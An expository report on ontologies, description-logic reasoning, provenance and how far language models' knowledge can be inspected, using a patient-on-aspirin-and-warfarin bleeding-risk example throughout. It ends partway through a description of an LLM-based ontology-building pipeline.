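# Ontologies, information extraction and language models: how far machine knowledge can be inspected

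## What it means to inspect what a machine knows

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs store information about the world and draw conclusions from it. For decades, researchers wrote this information as formal statements that people could read and programs could reason over. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead store what they have learned from text as billions of numbers, and they now do much of the work that people once wrote formal statements for. The two approaches differ in cost, in coverage, and in how far a person can check what the system holds and why it gives a particular answer. A small medical case shows the difference.

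### One question about patient P

Suppose a leaflet states that aspirin is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug) and that NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin. NSAIDs treat pain, swelling and fever, according to *NSAIDs*, a page by Britain's National Health Service. Warfarin prevents blood clots. Patient P takes both aspirin and warfarin. Is P at raised risk of bleeding?

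The leaflet is invented, but its content is ordinary medical advice. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* groups aspirin with ibuprofen and naproxen as NSAIDs, and warns that taking it with warfarin might cause bleeding problems. A person who reads the leaflet and knows what P takes can work out that the answer is yes.

A program needs the same knowledge in a stricter form. Three short statements and one rule will do:

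- aspirin, is a, NSAID
- P, takes, aspirin
- P, takes, warfarin
- Rule: if a patient takes an NSAID and also takes warfarin, that patient is at raised risk of bleeding.

Each of the three statements is a *triple*: a subject, a relation and an object. A *relation* is a link that can hold between things, such as "takes". A *class* is a kind of thing, such as "NSAID" or "patient". In logical notation, with "P, takes, aspirin" as shorthand for "P takes something that is aspirin", the rule reads:

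takes(p, d) ∧ NSAID(d) ∧ takes(p, w) ∧ warfarin(w) → at-raised-risk(p)

The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "then", and the rule holds for every patient p and all drugs d and w.

The rule and the statement that aspirin is an NSAID apply to every patient and belong to an *ontology*, which Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, defined as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some part of the world, made up of the objects someone chooses to recognise and the relations among them. The specification gives each class and relation a name, a description for human readers, and formal sentences, or *axioms*, such as "Every aspirin is an NSAID", that restrict how programs may use the name. The two triples about P belong instead to a *knowledge base*, a stored collection of statements about particular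 things. Gruber similarly distinguished data, which are plain facts about named objects, from knowledge, which needs sentences containing "every" or "some".

Software companies now use the word "ontology" more loosely. Isshiki (一色), who edits the Japanese developer site Deep Insider, compared several products in 2026 and found that Palantir's "ontology" includes business operations such as cancelling an order, while those of Databricks and Snowflake cover only the meaning of business terms and their link to the data. In this report, the word has a narrower sense, close to Gruber's, and means a formal, machine-readable statement of the classes and relations in a domain and the rules that hold among them.

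*Information extraction*, the automatic conversion of text into structured statements, can produce the triples. An extraction program that processed the leaflet should output "aspirin, is a, NSAID", ideally with a pointer to the source sentence. The output depends on the text, however. A US warfarin label, RemedyRepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), lists aspirin under "antiplatelet agents" and gives thirteen other drugs as examples of NSAIDs. The label warns of bleeding for both groups, but a program that extracted only the label's classes and then applied the leaflet's rule would miss P because its triples would not classify aspirin as an NSAID.

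The third form of the same knowledge is a *language model*, a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training adjusts the model's numerical *weights* until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Suppose someone types "P takes aspirin and warfarin; is P at raised risk of bleeding?" and the model answers "yes". The question supplied the facts about P, but whatever connects the two drugs to bleeding came from the weights. This is *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model can state from its weights alone. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on documents that change over the years, writes this setting as a = f(q), where a is the answer, f the model and q the question. If the user also pastes in the leaflet, the setting becomes a = f(q, D), where D is the documents. The model still answers "yes", but the user can no longer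 tell from that answer whether it came from the leaflet or the weights.

### Five questions

Knowledge is *inspectable* to the extent that a person can answer five questions about it:

- **Content:** what does the system hold?
- **Source:** where did it come from?
- **Derivation:** why does a conclusion follow?
- **Gaps:** what is missing?
- **Use:** does the record that the person inspects produce the system's behaviour?

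A reader can easily check the content of the leaflet, and can check the triples almost as easily after learning the notation. With triples, a program can also list every statement about aspirin in a collection of any size. A file of weights contains only numbers, with no entry for aspirin to look up. A person can question the model instead, but each reply shows what the model outputs for one wording of one question, and no number of replies provides a complete list of the model's content.

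The leaflet's source is its named publisher, and a reader can write to them. The triples above carry no source, so whoever builds the knowledge base has to record the *provenance*, or origin, of each statement. Training leaves no such record in the weights. A user can ask the model where its answer came from, and in *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines the reply by giving four models one-sentence documents and simple questions. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document states this fact or is an irrelevant one about Canada, but it then names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

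The researchers then edited the model's cache, the numbers a model stores for text it has processed and uses when processing later text. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the answer never changed the reported source. When they copied in the question-and-answer part from another run, with identical words but a different document, the report matched that run in every eligible case. So the report depends on something that happened during answering. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this reflects the use of a document or merely the presence of a relevant one, and they do not claim that such reports are accurate in general. A model's statement about its source is therefore weaker evidence than a stored link to a passage.

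The forms differ most in how far they let us inspect the derivation of a conclusion. With the leaflet, the reader has to do the reasoning. With the triples, a *reasoner*, a program that derives what follows logically from an ontology and a knowledge base, can show that the conclusion about P rests on exactly three triples and one rule, and that it no longer follows if any of the four is missing. A language model can also write an explanation, often a good one, but that explanation is more generated text. Earlier research cited by Afendulev and colleagues found that such explanations do not necessarily reveal the computation that produced the answer.

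The two-sentence leaflet doesn't mention ibuprofen, and a query for ibuprofen returns nothing from the triples. Depending on the convention they choose, the designers may treat a missing statement as unknown or as false. Sharing an ontology doesn't fill these gaps. In Gruber's account, it guarantees that programs' statements are consistent with the ontology, but not that the programs can answer every query its vocabulary allows.

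Even a wrong answer is weak evidence that a language model lacks a fact. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, put 19,137 general-knowledge questions to open models. They suspected that strict marking was rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so they also ran the models restricted to one unique name for each thing. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, rose from 32.3% to 46.0% with the restriction. The weights were the same both times, so a good part of the apparent ignorance came from how the test obtained and marked the answers.

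### Changing the record to test its use

The question of use is the easiest to forget, because people tend to assume that a machine uses a record they can read. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) recounts an old hypothesis, proposed by Brian Smith, that any intelligent machine will contain structures that outside observers naturally take as statements of what it knows, and that these structures play a causal and essential role in the behaviour that shows this knowledge. Inspecting such structures would answer two of the five questions, content and use, together. Many researchers who work on neural networks reject the hypothesis, and the survey treats the matter as open.

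In practice, a system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Gruber treated programs that share an ontology as black boxes. A program conforms if its inputs and outputs are consistent with the ontology, whatever it does inside. A hospital chatbot could display the three triples and the rule next to its answer about P, while a language model writes the answer from its weights. The triples and the rule would be correct and readable, but they need not have produced the "yes".

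To test whether an answer depends on a record, we can change the record and see whether the answer changes. Suppose we delete "aspirin, is a, NSAID" and ask about P again. A reasoner with no other source can no longer derive the raised risk. If the chatbot still answers "yes", it didn't need the triple for that answer, which probably came from its weights. Afendulev and colleagues made a change of this kind when they gave models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, with an instruction to follow relevant documents even against their own knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo". A true document could not have shown that the answer depended on the document, since the models answer "Paris" without it.

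A changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one. Suppose the knowledge base also holds the US label's classification and a second rule that antiplatelet agents raise the bleeding risk of patients on warfarin. The reasoner then still reaches the same conclusion after the NSAID triple is deleted, even if it had relied on that triple before. The tester has to block both derivations, or alter the record so that it implies a different answer, as the Tokyo document does.

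The same reasoning applies inside a language model, where the "record" is a pattern of numbers that a researcher believes stands for a fact. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the mechanisms that drive the behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise includes use among its four criteria for saying that a model holds a belief. The other three are accuracy, coherence and uniformity (roughly, that the representation works the same way across different subjects).

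Researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's internal state plays a causal role by changing it. Afendulev and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's internal state after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted that difference while two smaller models were answering, always in the direction that opposed the models' instructions. Subtracting it switched 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's to the remembered fact, and adding it switched 85% and 73% to the document's answer. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in one condition, where they switched 24%. The pattern plainly influences which source supplies the answer but does not fully determine it, and it is far from a readable sentence about France.

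### Inspectable does not mean true, complete or understandable

A knowledge base could contain "aspirin, is a, antibiotic" with a source, a date and a perfect record of every conclusion drawn from it, and the statement would still be false. Only evidence from outside the knowledge base can show whether a statement is true. *Aspirin increases bleeding risk in patients receiving warfarin*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, provides some for the warfarin rule. It reports a 2019 study that matched 1,844 patients who took both drugs without a clear medical reason for the combination with as many who took warfarin alone. After a year, 26.0% of the patients on both drugs had had a bleeding event, compared with 20.3% of those on warfarin alone. Matching patients gives weaker evidence than assigning drugs at random, so the figures support the rule but don't prove that aspirin caused the whole difference.

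The rule is also incomplete because it does not cover a patient on warfarin who stopped taking aspirin last week. Aspirin's effect on clotting lasts up to two weeks after the last dose, according to *Warfarin + NSAIDs*, a draft decision table for clinicians by Malone, Horn and Hansten. The table also includes questions about whether the NSAID is a skin gel, whether a suitable alternative exists and whether the patient takes a drug that protects the stomach. All of these affect what a doctor should do about P, but a reader could not tell that from the one-line rule.

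An ontology can be too large for a person to understand even when every line is clear. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with an accompanying ontology, has more than 350,000 concepts and millions of relationships (Talisman, 2026, *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*). At one minute per concept, reading the concepts alone would take about 5,800 hours, or close to three years of full-time work.

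## How a formal ontology states knowledge and explains its conclusions

A person can check one conclusion drawn from SNOMED CT without reading all of it, provided a program can pick out the few lines on which that conclusion depends. Reasoners can do this because a formal ontology is written in a logic that defines exactly which conclusions follow from which statements. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the standard language for publishing ontologies, and its logic is a *description logic*.

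### Patient P in description logic

Description logics have names for classes (Aspirin), relations (takes) and individuals (P). Authors combine these names into descriptions of further classes:

- A ⊓ B: everything that is both an A and a B
- A ⊔ B: everything that is an A or a B, or both
- ¬A: everything that is not an A
- ∃r.A: everything that the relation r links to at least one A
- ∀r.A: everything that r links only to As, including anything that r links to nothing at all
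- ⊤ and ⊥: the class of everything and the empty class

An axiom of the form A ⊑ B states that every A is a B. In this notation, the leaflet becomes two axioms:

1. Aspirin ⊑ NSAID
2. ∃takes.NSAID ⊓ ∃takes.Warfarin ⊑ AtBleedingRisk

The second covers anyone who takes some NSAID and also takes some warfarin. Aspirin is a class, and P takes particular tablets that belong to it. If we call P's aspirin tablets *a* and P's warfarin tablets *w*, the record of P consists of four facts:

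3. takes(P, a)
4. Aspirin(a)
5. takes(P, w)
6. Warfarin(w)

The conclusion follows in five steps:

- By 1 and 4, a is an NSAID.
- With 3, P takes an NSAID, so P belongs to ∃takes.NSAID.
- By 5 and 6, P belongs to ∃takes.Warfarin.
- P therefore belongs to both, which is the left side of axiom 2.
- By 2, P belongs to AtBleedingRisk.

### Truth in every model

Checking that each step is correct requires a definition of entailment. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (Rodler, 2016) gives the standard one. An *interpretation* is a non-empty set of things, together with a rule that assigns each individual name to one of the things, each class name to a set of them, and each relation name to a set of pairs of them. An interpretation satisfies A ⊑ B if the set for A lies inside the set for B, and it satisfies takes(P, a) if the pair of things named P and a is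 in the set for "takes". An interpretation that satisfies every statement in a knowledge base is a *model* of it (a sense unrelated to language models). A knowledge base K *entails* a statement α, written K ⊨ α, if every model of K satisfies α.

The six statements have infinitely many models. In one, the world contains only a person, some aspirin and some warfarin. Another also contains a million other patients. In a third, a and w are the same tablets and belong to both drug classes, which none of the six statements rules out. P is in AtBleedingRisk in every model, because any interpretation that leaves P out violates at least one of the six statements.

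A reasoner cannot check infinitely many models, so it either applies inference steps like the five above or tries to construct a model in which the conclusion is false. It is *sound* if everything it derives is entailed, and *complete* if it can derive everything that is entailed. Completeness makes a negative answer reliable. If a complete reasoner finds that "P takes ibuprofen" does not follow, the six statements have a model in which P takes no ibuprofen.

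### Finding the statements behind a conclusion

A *justification* for a conclusion α is a set of statements J, taken from the knowledge base, such that J ⊨ α and no smaller set inside J entails α. A simple deletion algorithm finds one:

- Start with J as the whole knowledge base, which must entail α.
- Take each statement in turn and ask the reasoner whether J without it still entails α.
- If it does, delete the statement for good. If it does not, put the statement back.
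- When every statement has had its turn, J is a justification.

Here is the run on P's six statements:

| Statement deleted | What no longer follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirin ⊑ NSAID | a is an NSAID | put back |
| 2. the rule | P is at risk, although P still meets the rule's conditions | put back |
| 3. takes(P, a) | P takes an NSAID | put back |
| 4. Aspirin(a) | a is an NSAID | put back |
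| 5. takes(P, w) | P takes warfarin | put back |
| 6. Warfarin(w) | P takes warfarin | put back |

The algorithm keeps all six statements, so they form the only justification. If the knowledge base had also contained Ibuprofen ⊑ NSAID, the algorithm would have dropped it, because the reasoner can derive the risk without it. One pass is enough because the logic is *monotonic*, meaning that extra statements never cancel a conclusion. If the conclusion no longer follows once statement 3 is removed, removing other statements as well cannot restore it.

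The algorithm needs only yes-or-no answers from the reasoner. Rodler calls this a black-box approach, in contrast to glass-box approaches, which modify the reasoner to track the axioms it uses. The black-box approach works with any reasoner, and Rodler says it uses less memory and performs better. But calling the reasoner once per axiom is too slow for an ontology with hundreds of thousands of axioms, so practical tools delete axioms in blocks or first reduce the ontology to the part that could be relevant to the question.

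A conclusion can have several justifications. Suppose we add the US label's classification and the second rule:

7. Aspirin ⊑ Antiplatelet
8. ∃takes.Antiplatelet ⊓ ∃takes.Warfarin ⊑ AtBleedingRisk

If the algorithm goes through the eight statements from first to last, it deletes 1 and 2, because 7 and 8 can replace them, and returns {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. If it goes from last to first, it returns {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. A person who sees only one of these results could easily believe that there is no other way to derive the conclusion.

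A program can find all the justifications by building a tree. It computes one justification, say {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, and opens a branch for each member, in which it removes that member from the knowledge base and searches again. The branches for 3, 4, 5 and 6 end immediately because what remains no longer entails the risk. In the branches for 7 and 8, the program finds {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and branches again on its members until those branches end too. This method finds every justification. If it missed one, each justification it did find would have a member outside the missed one, since no justification contains another. Some path down the tree would therefore remove only such members and leave the missed justification intact. The conclusion would still follow, so that branch could not have ended.

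When a branch ends, the statements removed along it form a *hitting set*, which contains at least one member of every justification. The minimal hitting sets here are {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {1, 7}, {1, 8}, {2, 7} and {2, 8}. To block both derivations, a tester has to delete every statement in one of these sets. Editors need hitting sets too, because Rodler shows that the minimal ones are also the minimal repairs of a faulty knowledge base. A faulty knowledge base can have a great many repairs. In one of Rodler's textbook-sized examples, four minimal sets of conflicting formulas produce ten possible repairs, and a study he cites counted 1,782 for a real knowledge base of 1,300 formulas.

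The number of justifications can grow exponentially with the number of axioms. For example, a class A₀ may be a subclass of both B₁ and C₁, each of which is a subclass of A₁. A₁ is then a subclass of both B₂ and C₂, which are subclasses of A₂, and so on. Each stage adds four axioms and doubles the number of routes from A₀ to the last class, and each complete route is a separate justification for the claim that every A₀ belongs to that class. Ten stages take 40 axioms and give 1,024 justifications, while twenty take 80 axioms and give more than a million. Even with twenty stages, the deletion algorithm finds one justification with 80 calls to the reasoner, and one is enough to show why the conclusion holds. A person needs the full list only to make sure that changes to the ontology remove the conclusion.

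### How long the reasoner takes

Every one of these methods calls a reasoner again and again, so its speed matters. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) describes description logics as decidable fragments of first-order logic, the general logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. There are exceptions. Rodler notes that a description logic becomes undecidable if it can express classes such as "persons whose co-workers coincide with their relatives". Among the decidable ones, the cost depends on which symbols the authors may use:

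| Logic | What authors can express | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "and" and "some" (⊓, ∃) | polynomial |
| ALC | also "or", "not" and "only" (⊔, ¬, ∀) | exponential |
| SROIQ, the basis of OWL 2 | also, for example, counting and chains of relations | doubly exponential, even with lucky guesses (2-NEXPTIME-complete) |

P's six statements use only ⊓ and ∃, so they fall within EL. Doubling the size of an EL ontology multiplies the reasoner's work by a limited factor. In ALC, a few more axioms can double the work, partly because each "or" can make the reasoner check two cases instead of one. In SROIQ, the worst case requires too much computation to finish for an ontology of any realistic size.

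These are worst-case limits, and Rodler points out that reasoners often do far better in practice. But with an ontology in full OWL 2, there is no guarantee that a reasoner will finish a given query overnight. A reasoner that runs out of time has returned neither "yes" nor "no", and an application has to show this to its users instead of treating it as a "no". People who build very large ontologies can avoid the problem by using only EL, but they then have to leave out anything that needs "or" or "not".

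### Whether people can follow a justification

A justification is short compared with the ontology, but a short text can be hard to understand. Rodler uses an example about a secretary called Pam, which in words comes to this:

- The researchers are exactly those who write only papers (Res ≡ ∀writes.Paper).
- Whoever writes anything is a researcher (∃writes.⊤ ⊑ Res).
- Every secretary belongs to the class Gen (Secr ⊑ Gen).
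- No member of Gen is a researcher (Gen ⊑ ¬Res).
- Pam is a secretary (Secr(pam)).

These five statements contradict one another, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Few people notice the contradiction at first reading. The first statement implies that anyone who writes nothing is a researcher, because such a person writes nothing other than papers. The second implies that anyone who writes something is a researcher. Everyone is therefore a researcher, including Pam, but the last three statements together imply that Pam is not.

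Rodler cites psychological studies in which people made systematic errors when they wrote or interpreted logical formulas. He adds that a person may fully understand one part of a knowledge base and still not see what follows from combining it with another. The number of lines in a justification is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to understand, and P's justification is easy even though it has six.

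A program can make the explanation clearer by trimming each axiom to the part that the contradiction depends on, which for Pam's first line is "whoever writes nothing is a researcher". It can also add the intermediate step, "so everyone is a researcher", and put the explanation into ordinary sentences. With both changes, a reader who knows no logic can see the contradiction. But the trimmed axiom is not itself in the ontology, so an editor who wants to correct the error needs a way to get from the trimmed version to the original.

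A contradiction of this kind also undermines every other justification. A knowledge base that contradicts itself has no models, so any statement is vacuously true in every model, and the knowledge base entails it. If somebody merged Pam's five statements with P's six, a reasoner could justify both the conclusion that P is at raised risk and the conclusion that P is not. The reasoner should confirm that the knowledge base is consistent before anyone relies on a justification.

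### Missing statements and misplaced ones

The six statements include nothing about whether P takes a drug that protects the stomach. P takes one in some of their models and not in others, so the statements entail neither answer. OWL is built on this *open-world* reading, in which a missing statement is unknown. Under a *closed-world* reading, which is usual in databases, a missing statement counts as false, so the conclusion would be that P doesn't take such a drug.

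Which reading is better depends on whether the record is complete. "No" is a sensible answer if a hospital pharmacy enters every drug that it gives to P, but it could be wrong if P also buys drugs at a supermarket. To get a definite "no" in OWL, an author must add an axiom that closes the list, for instance that P takes only aspirin and warfarin, and another that neither is a stomach protector.

The closed-world "no" also has a weaker explanation, because the answer rests on the absence of a statement, and no set of statements in the record can show that the record is complete. This kind of reasoning is also non-monotonic, since one new entry about a stomach drug would cancel the conclusion. The definition of a justification and the deletion algorithm therefore no longer apply without changes.

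The open-world reading surprises people most when they expect an ontology to catch mistakes. Suppose the ontology contains a *domain axiom* for "takes":

∃takes.⊤ ⊑ Patient

A domain axiom for "takes" can state that whatever takes something is a patient. If a clerk then enters takes(Ward7, a) by mistake, a reasoner concludes that Ward 7 is a patient instead of rejecting the entry. The conclusion must hold if the axiom and the entry are both true. The reasoner finds a contradiction only if the knowledge base also contains Ward(Ward7) and an axiom that no ward is a patient. Even then, the justification for the contradiction lists the clerk's error next to three correct statements, and a person has to decide which of the four is wrong.

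Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, call the two situations *contradiction* and *mismatch*. In a contradiction, the data break an axiom on either reading, for instance when one thing belongs to two classes that an axiom declares to have no members in common. In a mismatch, the data fail only a closed-world check, for instance because a domain axiom requires a type that nobody has entered. OWL would use the axiom to infer the missing type.

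SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) is a separate language for checking data, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. A SHACL *shape* lists conditions that the data must already meet. In the standard's own example, a shape for persons requires that each has at most one social security number and that each employer is a company. Bob has two numbers, and Calvin works for UntypedCompany, which has no triple stating its class. The validator reports both violations, giving the person, the relation and the failed condition for each. Bob's two numbers would also contradict an OWL axiom that allows only one. But given an axiom that people work only for companies, an OWL reasoner would find no error in Calvin's employer and would conclude that UntypedCompany is a company.

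Reasoning and validation can also interfere with each other. W3C allows, but doesn't require, a reasoner to add its conclusions to the data before a SHACL validator checks it. If the reasoner runs first and adds the type of Calvin's employer, the check passes and the report no longer shows that the type was missing. A clean validation report is therefore hard to interpret without a record of which inferences were added beforehand.

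### Where a statement came from

A justification for P's risk ends in six statements and does not explain why anyone should accept them. For that, someone has to record provenance. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), an ontology for this purpose, has three main classes: *entities*, such as documents and data; *activities*, which use and generate entities; and *agents*, the people, organisations or programs responsible. If a program extracted statement 1 from the leaflet, its provenance could read:

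- statement 1, wasDerivedFrom, leaflet
- statement 1, wasGeneratedBy, extraction run
- extraction run, used, leaflet
- extraction run, wasAssociatedWith, extraction program
- extraction program, actedOnBehalfOf, hospital

The activity can have a start and end time. Narrower relations mark a quotation, a revision or a *primary source*, which W3C describes as the product of an agent with direct experience of the subject. The leaflet would hardly count as a primary source for the claim about bleeding, though a study of patients might. A set of provenance statements can form a *bundle* with its own provenance, so a reader can find out who wrote the record and when.

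A triple has no fourth place for its source, so the builder has to name the statement, like "statement 1" here, and attach the source to that name. Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, does this by making every statement a node to which editors can attach references. According to *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), the most common link in these references is "stated in", which points to a source with its own Wikidata entry, and most references also lead outside Wikidata. Some claims have no reference, such as those that editors can treat as common knowledge.

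A reference can also be nearly worthless, as when it records only that a statement was "imported from" another Wikimedia project, such as an edition of Wikipedia. *SQuIREL* (2026), a framework that measures how richly Wikidata describes a thing, excludes these imports because they break Wikidata's policy on references. It scores the remaining references on their number and variety, and gives full marks for one distinct source per statement. A high score shows that there are sources to look up, but a count cannot establish whether they support the statements.

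Wikidata also keeps conflicting statements. Editors can give each statement a *rank* of preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* explains that normal is the default and that several values may all be correct, as with Barack Obama's two children. Multiple values can also reflect history, different points of view or different methods of measurement. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* examines ranks together with other ways to record uncertain or competing claims, including the reason a statement is deprecated. Aspirin could thus be classified both as an NSAID, with the leaflet as reference, and as an antiplatelet agent, with the US label as reference.

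A statement's rank can determine whether a program receives it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements* explains that the "best ranked" statements in a group are those with the highest rank, and never deprecated ones. If an editor marked the antiplatelet classification as preferred, a program that reads only best-ranked statements would no longer receive the NSAID classification, although visitors to the page could still see it. If the program could reach the conclusion only through axioms 1 and 2, it would miss P.

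Derived statements need provenance too. If a system stores "P is at raised risk" as a new fact without its justification, it will keep the fact after an editor deletes statement 1. Storing the justification lets the system find every conclusion that depended on the deleted statement, and lets a doctor trace the conclusion about P back to the leaflet and to P's record.

### Language models in the reasoner's place

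A language model can read axioms as text and answer questions about them, so it might replace the reasoner. In the 2025 workshop paper *Evaluating Large Language Models on OWL Lite Reasoning*, Damiano and Orciuoli tested this on an established benchmark ontology about universities, which has 43 classes and 32 relations. They split the ontology into pieces, and for each question a search program gave the model the pieces that seemed relevant. They wrote the 53 yes-or-no questions by hand. Just over half of the questions needed one inference step, most of the rest needed two, and about four needed three.

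Llama 4 Maverick answered 94% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 85%, Llama 3 70B 79%, QwQ-32B 77% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%, which is not far above chance. The number of steps mattered less than the kind of inference. Five of the six models made errors with transitive relations, such as "part of". Two of them wrongly inferred that Y is part of Z from the premises that X is part of Y and X is part of Z. Damiano and Orciuoli describe an earlier study of a simpler logic, DL-Lite, in which models also handled simple axioms but did much worse with transitivity or with larger collections of facts.

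These scores don't show how good language models can be at this work. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers told them to skip step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the results. With 53 questions, three more or fewer errors change a score by almost six points. The test also can't distinguish a faulty inference from a failed search, since a model can't apply an axiom it never received. The models also had instructions to treat anything unstated as false. From "X is part of Y" and "X is part of Z", an OWL reasoner would derive neither that Y is part of Z nor that it isn't, but the test counted "no" as correct. Damiano and Orciuoli leave the question of whether the models can tell "false" from "does not follow" for later work.

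Without a proof, a language model's explanation may not support its answer. One question asked whether "head of" is a special case of "member of". The answer is "yes", because the ontology has one axiom stating that heading an organisation is a special case of working for it, and another stating that working for it is a special case of being a member. Only Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" and cited both axioms. The other five models answered "no". Their explanations mostly described the need to check whether the ontology contains such an axiom, and never reported the result of a check. Damiano and Orciuoli found the same mismatch between explanation and answer across the questions that models got wrong, most often with the smallest model.

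Even at 94% accuracy, nothing in an answer shows whether it is one of the three errors. A user can check a reasoner's justification by giving it to a second reasoner, or by deleting one of its axioms and seeing that the conclusion no longer follows. With only a language model's "yes", the user must either trust it or run a reasoner on the whole ontology, in which case the language model has saved no work. A "no" is even harder to check, because the evidence for it would be an interpretation in which all the axioms are true and the statement is false.

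We can recover some of this by requiring the language model to name the axioms behind a "yes". For P, these would be the six statements. A reasoner can then test in one call whether those few axioms entail the conclusion, and can confirm that each is in the ontology. If both checks succeed, the conclusion follows from the ontology, even if the language model reached it another way.

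## Who writes an ontology, what it costs and where it goes wrong

A reasoner can confirm that P's risk follows from six statements, but someone has to write those statements first. That person has to know the subject, choose the classes and relations, and express them correctly in logic. For decades only people could do this, but language models can now draft an ontology from a paragraph of description. This reduces the work involved and changes which errors are likely.

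### Common knowledge by hand

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the largest attempt to write down by hand the common knowledge that people rely on without noticing. For example, a doctor who reads that P takes aspirin assumes that P swallows the tablets, and that a tablet taken ten years ago no longer matters. A program can use such knowledge only if someone states it.

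P's case shows why this is so much work. To make the warfarin rule cover the patient who stopped taking aspirin last week, an author has to add a date for each dose and an axiom about how long aspirin's effect lasts. A patient who skipped doses, or whose record gives only the month, requires further changes. Each change is small, but the author can't tell when no more will be needed, and every new axiom has to be consistent with the old ones.

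In return, people can read a justification for every conclusion the system derives. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that trustworthy AI needs explicit knowledge of this kind. Their case depends on the premise that people shouldn't rely on a conclusion unless someone can see what it rests on. An opponent can object that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. A defender can answer that experience covers only cases like those already seen, whereas a justification can expose a wrong step in a new case.

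Cyc did not spread widely, probably in large part because the approach is expensive. An organisation that wants such a system for its own subject needs authors who know both the subject and the logic, and it has to pay them for a long time before the system holds enough axioms to be useful.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against hand-built knowledge in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). There is a different reply to each premise of his argument.

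The argument starts from the fact that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Ontology reasoners also run faster on faster computers, but they benefit less. In a logic such as ALC, adding a few axioms can double the work in the worst case, which cancels the gain from a computer that is twice as fast.

The next premise is that learning and search improve as computing power grows, while hand-written knowledge grows only as fast as people can write. This was a strong point when people wrote every axiom, but language models can now write axioms too, so human writing speed is much less of a limit. Sutton's side can answer that this knowledge still comes from learning, and that the ontology only records part of what the model learned.

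Finally, Sutton argues that hand-built knowledge helps at first and gets in the way later, because designers arrange the system around their own way of thinking about the problem. He has largely been right about performance, since language models now do much of the work for which people once wrote ontologies. But his argument covers only performance, and a model that answers more questions correctly still has no list of its contents for a person to read. Sutton's side can reply that a perfectly readable system doesn't help P if it misses P's risk. Neither argument settles which system a hospital should choose if one is more accurate and the other more readable.

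### Renaming the symbols

The readability of an ontology can itself mislead. Drew McDermott objected in 1976 that a readable label such as UNDERSTAND shows nothing about what the program does. We can test how much of P's case depends on its labels by replacing every name with a meaningless one:

| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| Aspirin ⊑ NSAID | C1 ⊑ C2 |
| ∃takes.NSAID ⊓ ∃takes.Warfarin ⊑ AtBleedingRisk | ∃r.C2 ⊓ ∃r.C3 ⊑ C4 |
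| takes(P, a), Aspirin(a) | r(i, j), C1(j) |
| takes(P, w), Warfarin(w) | r(i, k), C3(k) |

A reasoner derives C4(i) in the same five steps as before, and the deletion algorithm again keeps all six statements. A reader can still check the derivation but cannot tell that it concerns bleeding. The renamed statements could equally describe pet owners, if C1 means poodles, C2 dogs, C3 cats, r "owns", and C4 people who own both a dog and a cat.

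Further axioms would rule out some of these readings, but no axiom can connect C3 to the tablets in P's cupboard. People make that connection by writing a description of the class and by entering "Warfarin" only for tablets that are warfarin. If an author typed "Ibuprofen" in the rule where "Warfarin" belongs, the reasoner would detect no error and P would get no warning. An audit of an ontology therefore needs people who know the subject as well as a reasoner, and it can also use programs that look for typical mistakes.

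### From questions to axioms

Methods for writing an ontology with a language model often skip systematic checks of this kind, as Fathallah, Das and colleagues, in *Extended NeOn-GPT*, point out. Their own pipeline includes automatic checks and follows NeOn, an established method for developing ontologies. The model receives a description of the subject in 120 to 150 words, 10 to 15 keywords, some worked examples and a profile of an expert to imitate. It sets out what the ontology is for, and the work then goes as follows:

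- The model writes *competency questions*, which the finished ontology should be able to answer. An example from chemistry asks which bioassay (a test of a substance on living material) researchers use to test ibuprofen.
- From the questions, the model extracts classes (Bioassay, Compound), relations (testedBy) and a hierarchy (Ibuprofen is a subclass of Compound).
- Ontology engineers select fragments of existing ontologies, and the model works them into the draft.
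- The model writes the draft in OWL and adds axioms about the relations, for instance that "has active ingredient" is the inverse of "is active ingredient of".
- The model adds named individuals, and comments for human readers.
- A parser checks the syntax, two reasoners look for contradictions, and a scanner called OOPS! looks for 41 common modelling mistakes.

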